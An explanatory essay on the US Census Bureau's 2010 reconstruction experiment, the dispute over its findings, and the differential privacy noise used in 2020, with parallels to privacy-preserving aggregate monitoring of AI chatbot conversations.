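# What the census differential privacy dispute teaches about privacy-preserving monitoring of AI conversations

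## How published totals can expose people, and three ways to prevent it

Statistical agencies collect confidential answers from people and publish totals. Disclosure avoidance methods keep those totals from revealing facts about any one person. The US Census Bureau, which counts the country's population every ten years, protected its 2020 tables by adding random error of a calculated size, and states and researchers have fought over that decision ever since. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned the method. Companies that run AI chatbots face a similar problem. They hold millions of private conversations and want to summarise them, partly to find misuse and harm, without exposing the people who wrote them.

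The census asks every household about the age, sex, race and ethnicity of its members. The Bureau adds up the answers for areas ranging from the whole nation down to the census block, which held 29 people on average in 2010. States use block figures to draw voting districts. Federal law forbids the Bureau to publish anything that identifies a respondent, which is hard to avoid when blocks are so small. According to the article *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, 44 percent of the US population has a combination of sex and age that nobody else in the same block shares. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, the figure is above 95 percent. A table that breaks down such a block by sex, age and race will contain many counts of one, each describing a single resident.

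Chatbot users type in things about their health, their jobs and their families. A provider that wants to know what people do with its product could have staff read the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Anthropic's system for summarising Claude conversations, gives several reasons against this: the material is sensitive, some of it would distress the reviewers, and no team could get through millions of messages a day. Software can instead sort similar conversations into topic clusters and write a title and a short description for each. A published cluster might be titled "help with disputing a rent increase" and list its share of all conversations. Grouping also helps with safety work, since a hundred accounts that each ask for one harmless piece of text may together be running a spam operation. But the descriptions can expose people, as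 the numbers can. A description that mentions a rare illness and a small town can identify a single patient, just as a count of one in a census table can identify a resident.

Aggregate monitoring studies many conversations through group counts and summaries, without people reading individual chats. Reviewing a single flagged account is different. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* describes automated tools that search for content that may break the company's rules, staff who may then read what the tools flag, and restrictions on the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* adds that reviewers consider whether a user may carry out an act of violence, that people can appeal enforcement decisions, and that the company refers some cases to the police. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, wrote about a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after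 telling Claude about violent ideas.

Account review has to identify individuals, so a method that hid them would defeat it. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes a research version of Clio, in which employees see no raw conversations, and a safety version whose results a small number of authorised staff can trace back to individual accounts. The safety version also omits the minimum cluster sizes, as Tamkin and colleagues explain. The protections on published summaries therefore don't protect a user whose account comes under review.

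### How a total gives someone away

Totals covering thousands of people can still expose one of them. *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-technical readers (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018), gives the example of two professors with access to the same student database. In March, one publishes an article reporting that 202 of the university's 3,005 first-year students come from families earning over $350,000 a year. In April, the other, unaware of the first article, reports that the figure is 201 of 3,004. A student who reads both articles works out that one first-year student from a family in that income group has left. She asks around, hears that John dropped out at the end of March, and now knows that his parents earn over $350,000 a year. A rule against publishing totals for small groups would have allowed both figures, because each covered about three thousand people.

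Reconstruction applies the same kind of deduction to a whole set of tables, working back from the published totals to the individual records. Take a block with three residents. One table counts two females and one male. Another counts one child and two adults. A third counts no girls. Only a boy and two women fit all three tables. If a fourth table gives the race of the block's male residents, the attacker also learns the boy's race. Real tables are larger and the attacker needs a computer, but the principle is the same. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2003 proof by Dinur and Nissim that an attacker who gets too many answers that are too accurate can rebuild a database almost exactly.

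The boy's record still has no name on it. Re-identification links a record, or any published statistic or summary, to a particular person, and it takes outside knowledge. A neighbour who knows which family on the block has a son can supply the name. A stranger would need to cross-reference the record with a commercial database of names, addresses and ages. *Understanding Differential Privacy and Its Impact on 2020 Census Data* (Ford and Danahy, 2021) calls this a linkage attack. The distinction between reconstruction and re-identification matters in the census dispute because a reconstructed file of nameless records does not by itself reveal who anyone is.

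People can also be re-identified without any reconstruction. In the late 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, looked for the governor of Massachusetts in a file of hospital visits from which a state agency had removed the names. She matched his sex, birth date and ZIP code against the voter list, found a single record that fitted, and posted him his medical history. In 2006 AOL released three months of search histories from 650,000 users with the names removed, and *The New York Times* soon identified one of them. Search histories are probably the closest precedent for chatbot logs, since both contain free text that people typed assuming nobody was reading. With topic summaries, too, the simpler danger is that a colleague or relative recognises someone from a telling detail. Reconstruction in the census sense would need many overlapping counts of the same conversations.

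### Coarsening, suppression and noise

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), the order that now governs the Census Bureau's publications, sorts protections into three categories.

Coarsening means publishing less detail, through rounding, grouping or ranges. A census table can give the number of residents aged 30 to 34 without giving the number aged 32. Similarly, a chatbot company can publish a cluster on "living with a chronic illness" without naming the disease. The published information is still true, but less precise. This is a problem for people who need the detail, such as a school planner who wants to know how many five-year-olds live in a district and gets a count of children under ten.

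Suppression means leaving out a figure or a group because it covers too few people. The 1970 census withheld tables that covered fewer than five households, and a chatbot company can drop every cluster that comes from fewer than, say, fifty users. But readers can sometimes work out a missing figure by subtraction. If a town has 40 residents over 80, and the table shows 18, 12 and 8 for three of its four neighbourhoods and a blank for the last, the missing figure must be 2. The publisher has to blank out a second neighbourhood to protect the first, and in a large set of tables these extra blanks multiply. They also fall mostly on small places and small groups, so an analyst who uses the remaining figures gets a picture skewed towards large ones. Two batches of tables that are each safe alone may also reveal the missing figures when someone combines them.

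Noise is random error of a chosen size, which the publisher adds to a figure before releasing it. A block with 12 residents over 65 might appear in the census with 11 or 14, and a cluster of 12 conversations might appear with 13. Nissim and colleagues retell the story of the two professors with noise added. The database returns 204 in March and 199 in April, and the student can no longer tell whether anyone wealthy has left. The drawback is that the published figures are deliberately inaccurate. The Census Bureau also counts two other methods as noise: record swapping, in which it exchanges the details of similar households in different places, and synthetic data, which a statistical model generates.

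Much of the case against noise rests on the fact that coarse or incomplete tables contain no deliberate errors. But the Census Bureau concedes in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) that coarsening and suppression can reduce the amount and detail of the data it publishes, especially for small areas and small population groups, where the confidentiality risks are highest. Coarsening can remove a small group's detail, suppression can remove its figure, and noise can introduce an error into that figure.

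### Differential privacy

Noise by itself promises little. If the error is too small, subtraction still works, and if it is too large the table is useless. Differential privacy, which Dwork and her co-authors first presented in 2006, is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a publisher releases. In words: every possible publication must be almost as likely with a given person's record in the data as without it. Formally, let M be the procedure that turns a set of records into a publication, using some random draws along the way. Let x and x′ be two sets of records that are identical except that one of them contains one extra person. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible publications,

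Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(x′) ∈ S)

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and ε (epsilon) is a number that the publisher chooses. At ε = 0 the two probabilities must be equal, so nobody's record can affect the result and the publication carries no information. At ε = 0.1 they may differ by a factor of about 1.1, and at ε = 1 by a factor of about 2.7. A smaller epsilon means more noise and more protection.

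Nissim and colleagues show how this limits what an observer can come to believe. Suppose an insurer reads a medical study that did not include Gertrude and concludes that she has a 50 percent chance of some illness. Had the study included her, its results could have raised that estimate to at most 73 percent at ε = 1, or 52.5 percent at ε = 0.1. An estimate of 1 percent could have risen to at most 2.7 percent at ε = 1. As a rule of thumb, they suggest an epsilon between about 0.001 and 1.

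Coarsening and suppression by fixed rules cannot satisfy differential privacy, however cautious the rules. Differential privacy limits the factor by which one person's record can change the probability of any output. A fixed rule always gives the same output for the same data, so some output will be certain with a person's record and impossible without it. A coarse table may be perfectly safe in practice, but no value of epsilon applies to it.

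Epsilon also adds up across publications. If a company publishes ten monthly reports at ε = 0.1 each, a person whose data went into all ten has a total exposure of at most ε = 1. The company can therefore set a limit on this total in advance, called the privacy-loss budget, and stop publishing when it reaches the limit. The limit holds whatever an attacker already knows, and no later calculation on the published figures can weaken it.

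Differential privacy does not hide facts about groups. Dwork (2011) tells a parable about Mary, a smoker, whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. The finding harms her, but her premiums would have risen whether or not she took part, so the study did not breach her privacy as differential privacy defines it. Similarly, if a company published the finding that workers in one trade often ask its chatbot about heavy drinking, an employer might think worse of everyone in the trade, including people who have never used a chatbot. Tamkin and colleagues list harm to communities among the risks that remain after their own safeguards, and differential privacy would not remove it. Nor does differential privacy, in the usual arrangement, protect anyone from the holder of the data, which keeps the exact records and adds noise only to what it publishes.

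### The same noise on 12 people and on 1,200

For a simple count, the standard method is to add noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. If each person adds at most one to the count, the standard deviation of the noise, a measure of its typical size, is √2 divided by ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1. It is the same for a group of a dozen as for a group of a million, because the noise only has to hide one person's presence, which changes either count by at most one.

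So a count of 12 and a count of 1,200 get the same noise. Nineteen times in twenty the error is no larger than three, which puts the smaller count somewhere between 9 and 15 and the larger between 1,197 and 1,203. As a share of the count, the typical error is about 12 percent for the small group and about 0.1 percent for the large one. Stronger protection widens both errors and leaves the ratio between them where it was:

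| Epsilon | Standard deviation of the noise | Typical error on a count of 12 | Typical error on a count of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 24% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 14 | 118% | 1.2% |

At ε = 0.1 the figure for the small group is useless, while most users of the larger figure would hardly notice the noise. Everyone in the data has the same mathematical protection, but nearly all of the loss in accuracy falls on the small group. Gary Howarth, a scientist at NIST, the US standards body, has pointed out that small groups tend to stand out and may need more noise, which would make their figures even less accurate.

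If an analyst sums the counts for a hundred blocks of 12 people, each with independent noise at ε = 1, some of the errors cancel, and the total of 1,200 is typically off by about 14, or 1.2 percent. That is far less than the 12 percent error on each block, but roughly ten times the error of a single noisy count of all 1,200 people.

All of this assumes one record per person, which suits a census better than a chatbot, where a heavy user might have fifty conversations in the same cluster. Hiding that user's presence in a count of conversations at ε = 1 requires fifty times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 71, so a count of 1,200 would typically be off by about 6 percent. A company can avoid this by counting users instead of conversations, so that each person adds at most one to the count, but it then doesn't learn how many conversations there were.

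## The Census Bureau's attack on its own 2010 tables

The Census Bureau added noise to its tables long before it adopted differential privacy. After the 1980 census it stopped suppressing figures, because users complained about the gaps and because the remaining figures could still expose people. From 1990 it relied on swapping households between areas before tabulating the data.

Suppose the only Asian household on a block is a family of two adults and two children. In its data, the Bureau swaps them with a white family of two adults and two children from a nearby block. Someone who then finds an Asian girl of six in a block's table can't be sure that she lives there. In 2000 and 2010 the Bureau matched households only on their number of residents and number of adults, so swapping never changed either total for a block. Households on small blocks, and households unlike their neighbours,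 were more likely to be selected. The Bureau kept its definition of "nearby" secret and told users not to assume that a count of one or two revealed anything about a real person.

The Census Bureau was much stricter with its microdata, the files of individual records without names, than with its tables. For 2010 it released only a ten percent sample of the microdata and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 residents. The tables covered everybody and went down to blocks with a single resident, because the Bureau assumed that a table reveals less than the records behind it. Some officials already had doubts, according to *Declaration of John M. Abowd* (Abowd, 2021), a court statement by the Bureau's chief scientist at the time. In January 2010 the chair of the Bureau's disclosure review board warned that 40 percent of North Dakota's blocks had only one household. In 2015 the Bureau set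 up a team to find out whether its protections still worked.

### Reconstructing a block of four people

A hypothetical block has four residents and four published tables. The table of sex by age lists a girl of 6, a man aged 35 to 39, a man aged 45 to 49 and a woman aged 70 to 74. The table of race lists three white residents and one Asian resident. A third table, which covers only adults, lists two white residents and one Asian resident, so the girl is white. The last table, race by sex, shows that the Asian resident is female. No table gives the race of the woman aged 70 to 74, but together they show that she is the Asian resident.

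A computer does the same with equations. The unknowns are the numbers of residents with each combination of characteristics, and every published figure is a sum of some of them. The sex and age table for the invented block, for example, gives

n(woman 70–74, white) + n(woman 70–74, Asian) = 1

Each unknown must be a whole number, zero or larger. Software searches for values that satisfy all the equations together. If only one set of values does, the attacker knows those are the records, without having seen any confidential data. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), the full account of the Bureau's experiment, prints the only set of sixteen records that fits the tables for a real block in Jefferson County, Alabama, where twelve Black and four white people lived.

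### What the Bureau reconstructed and whom it named

The first version of the experiment used about 6.2 billion of the more than 150 billion statistics the Bureau had published from the 2010 census. They came from block tables of race, Hispanic origin, sex and age, and from tables for census tracts, which are larger areas made up of blocks. The block tables gave single years of age for young people and bands of two to five years for most adults. The tract tables gave exact ages, but only for the tract as a whole. Commercial optimisation software solved the equations formed from these statistics and produced a record for each of the 308.7 million residents, with a block, sex, age, race and Hispanic origin.

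The team then compared these records with the confidential originals from before swapping. All five facts were right for 46.5 percent of the population, or 71 percent if ages could be off by one year. The block was always correct because swapping had not changed any block's population.

To attach names to the reconstructed records, the team used marketing databases that the Bureau had bought from five companies around 2010. It worked out which block each listed person lived on, and linked the person to a reconstructed record if the block and sex agreed and the age was within a year. This produced 138 million matches. The team checked them against the confidential census file and confirmed 52 million, or 17 percent of the population. A match was confirmed if the file listed that name on that block and the rest of the record was correct, with age correct to within a year. In a worst case, where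 the attacker's names, addresses, sexes and ages were as accurate as the census's own, the team confirmed 179 million.

Abowd called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", but the Bureau chose differential privacy before it had all of them. In July 2018, Abowd reported in *Staring-Down the Database Reconstruction Theorem*, slides for a statistics conference, that the tables could be reconstructed and that the risk of re-identification was small. The 52 million figure came out in February 2019. Abowd and colleagues confirm that the 2018 decision rested on the reconstruction results alone.

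Their full account reruns the attack with a slightly different set of 34 tables, four of the five commercial databases, and the age bands of the block tables as the standard for a match:

| | First results | Full account |
|---|---|---|
| Records right on all five facts, exact age | 46.5% | 46.6% |
| Same, age up to one year off | 71.0% | – |
| Same, age in bands | – | 91.9% |
| Names attached using commercial data | 138 million | 166 million |
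| Of these, confirmed | 52 million | 68 million |
| Confirmed with census-quality names and ages | 179 million | 209 million |

### How much of this was luck

People on the same block tend to be alike, so an attacker can guess many of their characteristics correctly. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected that the Bureau had never compared its results with guesswork. They simulated 10,000 blocks, the same sizes as real ones, and filled them with people of random age and sex. Then they drew 10,000 more random combinations of age and sex and looked for each one in every block. They found a match 52.6 percent of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right for 77.8 percent of people. Together, these rates imply that 40.9 percent of random records would match a real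 resident, compared with 46.5 percent for the Bureau's reconstruction from billions of statistics.

The Bureau's own results seemed to support Ruggles and Van Riper. The match rate rose with block size, although small blocks ought to be the easiest to reconstruct. And when the Bureau swapped half the households in a test, the match rate fell only from 44.6 to 42.7 percent. Ruggles and Van Riper argued that most of the matches must have been chance, since replacing half the residents made so little difference.

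Part of this argument fails. Ruggles and Van Riper's simulation lets any number of random records match the same resident, so ten imaginary women of 40 would all count as hits on a block with one real woman of 40. The Bureau allowed each resident only one match. Exact age is also the detail the block tables reveal least well. The tables directly give the number of males and females in each age band, so an attack that uses age bands has to guess only race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper acknowledge this, writing that one set of block tables can "easily be rearranged" into nearly perfect individual records. When Abowd and colleagues raised the share of households swapped from 5 to 50 percent, the exact-age match rate fell from 47 to 33 percent, a much larger drop than in the earlier test.

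But their main objection is correct. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, showed that predicting the majority race of each block works about as well as the Bureau's attack. Abowd and colleagues tested this on the confidential records and found that, with commercial data, the majority-race guess was right for 76 million people, compared with 68 million for the reconstruction. So neither the 52 million nor the 68 million is a valid count of people whom the tables exposed.

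### People unlike their neighbours

In its reply, the Bureau applies the test from Dwork's parable of the smoker and considers what an attacker could have learned if the person had never taken part. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 percent of residents described themselves as white in 2020, so anyone who guesses that a given resident is white will nearly always be right, even without her form. But in a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, the tables without the Asian resident's form would show only nine white people, and a guess based on them would get the tenth resident's race wrong. If an attacker with the full tables gets it right, the information can only have come from that resident's own form.

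Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at the 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block, who were the only resident of their sex and age band there, and whose block had only one possible reconstruction. They compared the attack with two kinds of guessing, one that always picks the block's most common race and ethnicity and one that picks at random in proportion to the block's mix. The table shows how often each method was right about the people it had attached a name to.

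| Group and outside data | Reconstruction | Most common race | Proportional guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial data | 41% | 46% | 40% |
| Everyone, census-quality data | 78% | 77% | 66% |
| The 3.4 million, commercial data | 95% | 3% | 21% |
| The 3.4 million, census-quality data | 95% | 3% | 20% |

The critics are right about the population as a whole but wrong about people who stood out. An attacker could infer those people's race from the published tables almost as accurately as from the confidential file.

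The number of people affected depends on the attacker's data. The paper's abstract gives the number as 3.4 million, but that is the size of the whole group. With census-quality data, the attack linked 2.4 million of them and correctly inferred race and ethnicity for 2.3 million. With the commercial data an attacker could have bought in 2010, it was correct for 560,000, or roughly one American in 550. The number is larger under a looser definition, which covers the 23.8 million or so people who lived on blocks with fewer than a hundred residents and differed from the majority there. When the attack assigned a race to one of them, it was correct more than half the time.

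These are also the people whom swapping was supposed to protect. The method concentrated on small blocks. On blocks with fewer than ten residents, only 74 percent of the swapped records agreed with the originals, against 96 percent nationally. But only 2.6 percent of the population lives on blocks that small, and people who stand out live everywhere. Even with half of all households swapped, the attack was still right about 76 percent of the people it linked in the group of 3.4 million, and Abowd and colleagues report that most statistics became far less accurate than under the Bureau's 2020 noise system. A return to the suppression rules of 1980 would have removed up to 88 percent of the block tables that states need for drawing districts. The 2020 system reduced the attack's success rate to 22 percent, about the level of the proportional guess. All the authors worked for the Bureau as employees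 or contractors when they did this research, and nobody outside can rerun the parts that use confidential records. They did publish the code, so anyone can repeat the reconstruction itself.

### Which records an attacker can trust

An attacker can make little use of a reconstructed file without knowing which of its records are accurate. Muralidhar (2022) argued in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the 2010 tables, that each attaches different identities to the records, and that the Bureau had simply reported one of them.

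Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating how far any two reconstructions could differ. In 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, they can't differ at all if ages are grouped into bands. Nationwide, no alternative reconstruction could change more than 20.1 percent of the records. An earlier calculation that left out two of the race tables found only one possible record for 83 million people, so an attacker who added more tables could probably determine more records. Even an exact reconstruction recovers only the file the Bureau produced after swapping households, and the attacker can't tell which households were moved.

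For the other 30 percent of blocks, an attacker could still try to sort likely records from unlikely ones. Dick, Dwork, Kearns and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, built an attack that ranks candidate records by how likely they are to be real. When the researchers checked the candidates against the true data, those near the top of the list matched at a high rate. But the attack gives only a ranking, so someone without the true data wouldn't know whether the top thousand were 95 percent right or 60 percent right, and could use the list only to decide which records to check first. *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction* (2023) tested the ranking and concluded that it cannot guide re-identification and does not justify the accuracy lost to differential privacy.

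*Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, which Abowd co-wrote, concedes that reconstruction alone is not a disclosure. An attacker still needs names, and the commercial lists of names were poor, with only 37 percent of entries agreeing with the census on person, block, sex and age band. Ruggles, in *Response to Hullman's Blog Post*, quotes the Bureau's acting director, Ron Jarmin, as writing that more than half of the matches were wrong and that an outside attacker "has no means of confirming them". Abowd disagreed with his director, writing that an attacker could contact a sample of the people named, or compare several commercial sources and keep the names on which they agree.

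Ruggles thinks any investigator would give up on discovering how many of the matches were wrong. That's plausible for the whole list, but an attacker could use the tables to find the blocks with a single solution and the residents who are the only ones of their sex and age band, and keep only those. The attacker could also use block size. With commercial data, the first version of the attack was right for 72 percent of the names it attached on blocks with fewer than ten residents, and for 21 percent on blocks with more than a thousand. *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census motivation for using differential privacy* (Hullman, 2021) had pressed the point about tiny blocks, and Ruggles partly conceded. He still considered the reconstruction there too inaccurate to be useful, since it got the exact record wrong nearly 80 percent of the time. In his simulation, random guessing of age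 and sex alone was wrong 97 percent of the time. But he suggested that the Bureau merge tiny blocks with larger ones, because without swapping the tiny blocks might pose a risk.

### No known victim

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which an outsider used the 2010 tables to identify a respondent. Ruggles and Van Riper don't rely on this, but it fits their conclusion that intruders pose no realistic threat. They also give a reason to expect no such cases, which is that the census asks for a few basic facts, many of which are in voter and property records. An attacker who already had someone's name, address, sex and age would have to do a lot of work just to learn their race.

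The absence of known victims suggests that the tables haven't attracted many criminals or marketers, since large-scale fraud or harassment would probably have left some trace in the fifteen years since the Bureau published them. It is much weaker evidence about whether the attack works. The critics' point that outsiders can't confirm their matches partly explains why there are no confirmed outside matches, so the two arguments aren't independent. Most victims would also never find out. *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale, 2019) describes a block with two residents and a published average age of 35. Either resident can work out the other's age by subtraction, and nobody else would know. A landlord who learned from the tables that a flat held more people than the lease allowed would have no reason to mention where the information came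 from.

Abowd and colleagues see greater harm in revealing household facts like that one. They list same-sex marriages, adopted children and older people living alone, and say they used race and ethnicity only as an illustration. But they reconstructed none of those other facts, so they can only extrapolate how accurate an attack on them would be. The blog *Ted is writing things* describes a related case that Keyes and Flaxman have taken up. If an attacker reconstructs two successive releases and links the same person across them, a changed answer to the question about sex can reveal that the person is transgender.

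Outsiders have found weaknesses in the Bureau's other publications. Latanya Sweeney, who had re-identified the governor of Massachusetts in hospital data, later showed the Bureau one in its Survey of Income and Program Participation. The Bureau changed the survey's rules at once, adding noise and delaying the release of data on major life events. A long stretch without such reports is weaker evidence of safety when few people are looking, and someone who wanted the information for their own use would have no reason to report a weakness.

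The legal ban on publishing identifiable data also applies even if no outsider has ever identified anyone. The 2010 census records stay confidential for 72 years, until 2082, and the Bureau can't take the tables back. Until then, an attacker can run the same tables through better software and match them to better lists of names.

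## The noise added to the 2020 census

For 2020 the Bureau replaced swapping with the TopDown Algorithm, which counts the confidential census records, adds noise to the counts, and converts the noisy counts into a new file with one invented record per resident. The Bureau's tabulation software then produces the published tables from this file. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes the version used for the redistricting data, which the Bureau released to the states in August 2021. The redistricting tables cover race, Hispanic origin, whether people are 18 or over, and whether they live in a household or in group quarters such as a prison or a student dormitory.

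### From the nation down to the block

Census blocks nest within block groups, then tracts, counties, states and the nation. Adding noise only to the blocks and summing them to get the larger areas makes the errors accumulate. Abowd and colleagues give an example in which the noise on each block's population has a standard deviation of one person. The national total, summed over the 5.9 million blocks where people could live, would have a standard deviation of about 2,400. If the same privacy budget is instead divided among separate measurements at each of the six levels, every measurement, from the block to the nation, has a standard deviation of about 2.4.

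The algorithm therefore works as follows:

1. It counts the residents of every area at every level in up to eleven ways. One count is the total population, another splits the residents by race, and the most detailed has 2,016 entries, one for each combination of race, Hispanic origin, age group and type of housing.
2. It adds separate noise to every one of these figures, always a whole number. Some results are negative.
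3. Starting with the nation, it looks for the non-negative figures closest to the noisy ones, giving more weight to measurements with less noise. Then it rounds them to whole numbers.
4. It treats the national figures as settled and repeats the third step for the states, which must now add up to the nation.
5. It does the same for counties, tracts, block groups and blocks.

All of the protection comes from the second step. As Ford and Danahy point out, the later processing fits the data to the file format and makes it easier to use.

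The Bureau used noise that follows a bell-shaped curve because it was more accurate in tests than the alternative the Bureau had tried first. Privacy loss from this noise is measured in rho (ρ), which adds up across figures as epsilon does. A count that receives ρ of the budget gets noise with a standard deviation of 1/√ρ. The final budget for the tables about people was ρ = 2.56. Because this total is fixed, less noise in one figure means more in another.

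| Level | Share of the budget | Noise on the total population (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% | none |
| State | 35.1% | none |
| County | 10.9% | 2.2 |
| Tract | 16.8% | 2.5 |
| Block group | 30.6% | 1.8 |
| Block | 4.0% | 89 |

The Bureau published state populations without noise and used most of the states' share to count American Indian and Alaska Native areas accurately. Reservations often cross county lines, so the algorithm separates these areas from the rest of each state at the start. The Bureau also redrew the block groups for the algorithm's internal use, to better fit towns and other local governments.

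A block's own privacy budget goes almost entirely to the most detailed count, where each entry gets noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Little is left for measuring the block's total directly, so that measurement is too noisy to be of much use. The block's published population depends mostly on the detailed entries and on the counts the algorithm has already fixed for the block group.

### What the Bureau published without noise

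The Bureau exempted three kinds of figures from the noise:

- the total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico
- the number of housing units in each block
- the number and type of occupied group quarters in each block

The state totals decide how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives, and the Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration" for that purpose. The Bureau treats the counts of homes and facilities as public knowledge because it shares address counts with local governments so they can check its lists. It does add noise to the number of people living in them, so a reader can be sure that a block has a prison but not how many prisoners it holds.

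The list of figures exempt from noise no longer includes each block's total and adult populations, which swapping had left unchanged. *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (2025) describes this much shorter list as the most important difference between the 2010 and 2020 censuses. An exempt figure formally has unlimited privacy loss, but the Bureau leaves exempt figures out of its privacy-loss accounting. The privacy guarantee also covers records only after the Bureau has filled in missing answers, so it doesn't apply directly to what people wrote on their forms.

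### A block of twelve people

An invented block has five homes and twelve residents: nine white adults, two white children and one Asian adult, none of them Hispanic. The noisy measurements might show seven white adults, six white children and minus one Asian adult. They might also show four Black adults, though the block has no Black residents. Most of the block's 2,016 entries are truly zero, and noise makes many of these positive or negative too.

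The algorithm uses the block group's figures to remove much of this noise. If it has already set the block group's count of Pacific Islander children to zero, none of the blocks can have any. It then adjusts all the blocks together until no count is negative and the blocks add up to the block group's figures. The invented block might end up with 7.7 white adults, 4.2 white children, no Asian adults and 2.1 Black adults, which round to eight, four, zero and two. The Bureau would publish a population of 14, in five homes.

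An error of two people is ordinary. When the Bureau ran the final settings on its 2010 records, about half of the blocks with 10 to 99 residents were within four people of the true count, and 95 percent had errors between −12 and +13. A neighbour who knows that an Asian adult lives on the invented block learns nothing from the zero, and a stranger can't tell whether either Black adult exists. The algorithm also processes people and homes separately, so a small block can show more occupied homes than residents. Abowd and colleagues therefore warn against dividing one figure by the other in thinly populated places.

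### Why small counts rise and large ones fall

The noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it. The bias comes from the rule against negative counts. Suppose a block group has 50 Asian residents, who all live in one of its 20 blocks. The other 19 blocks have true counts of zero, and noise with a standard deviation of 3.2 pushes roughly half of them below zero and half above. The software raises the negative ones to zero. If it left the positive ones alone, those 19 blocks would show about 24 Asian residents in total.

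But the block group must still have 50 Asian residents, so the software has to take the surplus away again. It lowers every positive count by a similar amount, including that of the block where everyone really lives. In this simple version, the large block loses about four people on average and the 19 empty blocks gain four between them. The Bureau's test on the 2010 records shows the same pattern in total population:

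| True population of the block | Median error | Average size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | 2.7 |
| 1 to 9 | +1 | 3.3 |
| 10 to 99 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 100 to 999 | −5 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 or more | −26 | 27.1 |

The Bureau could have avoided this bias by publishing the noisy measurements unprocessed, negative numbers included. Its tabulation software couldn't handle negative numbers, and Abowd and colleagues remark that readers might find a count of −1.3 people strange. Ford and Danahy report that many experts consider the processing a response to a political constraint, since most users with statistical training could work with the unprocessed figures. The Bureau reduced the bias by making the algorithm settle total populations first at most levels and then fill in the detail. Its researchers showed that no processing method can remove the bias completely as long as the output has to consist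 of whole people. They also note that any method that forbids negative counts but can change a zero to another number, including swapping, has this problem.

### How the budget grew

The Bureau published test files from October 2019 onwards so that users could judge the accuracy. It made them from 2010 records, because choosing settings by looking at the 2020 records would itself have leaked information about them. For the public it converted rho into epsilon, at a value that the true privacy loss has at most a one in ten billion chance of exceeding. The middle rows come from the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021):

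| Release | Epsilon, people | Epsilon, housing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 and May 2020 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| September and November 2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| April 2021, main version | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final settings, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of the Bureau's senior career executives, chose the budget. It mostly set accuracy targets and asked for the smallest budget that met them, whereas the textbook approach is to choose a level of protection and then maximize accuracy. The main target, meant to let courts apply the Voting Rights Act, covered places of at least 500 people. In those places, the largest racial or ethnic group's published share of the population had to be within five percentage points of its true share at least 95 percent of the time. Staff searched for the budget one geographic level at a time,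 starting with the nation, and arrived at the April 2021 figure.

Users of the April file complained about the figures for tribal areas, small towns, and race and ethnicity. They also found that errors differed between large and small places and between diverse and uniform ones. The committee met for four and a half hours between 3 and 8 June 2021 and approved a privacy-loss budget of 19.61. The Census Bureau (2021) wrote that most of the increase went to population totals and to race and ethnicity at the block group level and above. It refused requests for nearly perfect block figures because publishing them would have left no working protection.

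The committee cut the blocks' budget for people from a ρ of about 0.53 in the April settings to about 0.10 in the final ones. The blocks' share fell from half of the budget to 4 percent of a much larger one. The larger epsilon therefore came with more noise on the blocks' own measurements and more accurate figures for every geographic level above them.

### What an epsilon of 19.61 allows

Nissim and colleagues suggested an epsilon of about 1 at most. The 2020 redistricting data had an epsilon of 19.61, which, taken at face value, guarantees almost no privacy. It allows a set of tables to be up to e^19.61, or about 330 million, times as likely with a person's true record as with some other record in its place. If an observer thought a claim about a resident had a one in a million chance of being true, the tables could, at the limit of the bound, make the observer 99.7 percent sure of it.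 Later releases from the same census add to the privacy loss.

Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, call it a mistake to sum up the protection in a single number. They consider an attacker who knows everyone's record except one person's, and who has two candidates for that one. The attacker wants to reject the first candidate wrongly no more than 1 percent of the time. Without any published data, she can recognise the second candidate, when it is the true one, at most 1 percent of the time.

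| What limits the attacker | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| An epsilon of 19.61, by any method | almost 100% |
| A rho of 2.63 (people and housing), by any method | 70% |
| The actual noise, candidates differ in everything | 49% |
| The actual noise, candidates differ only in race | 18% |
| The actual noise, candidates differ only in block, within one block group | 3% |

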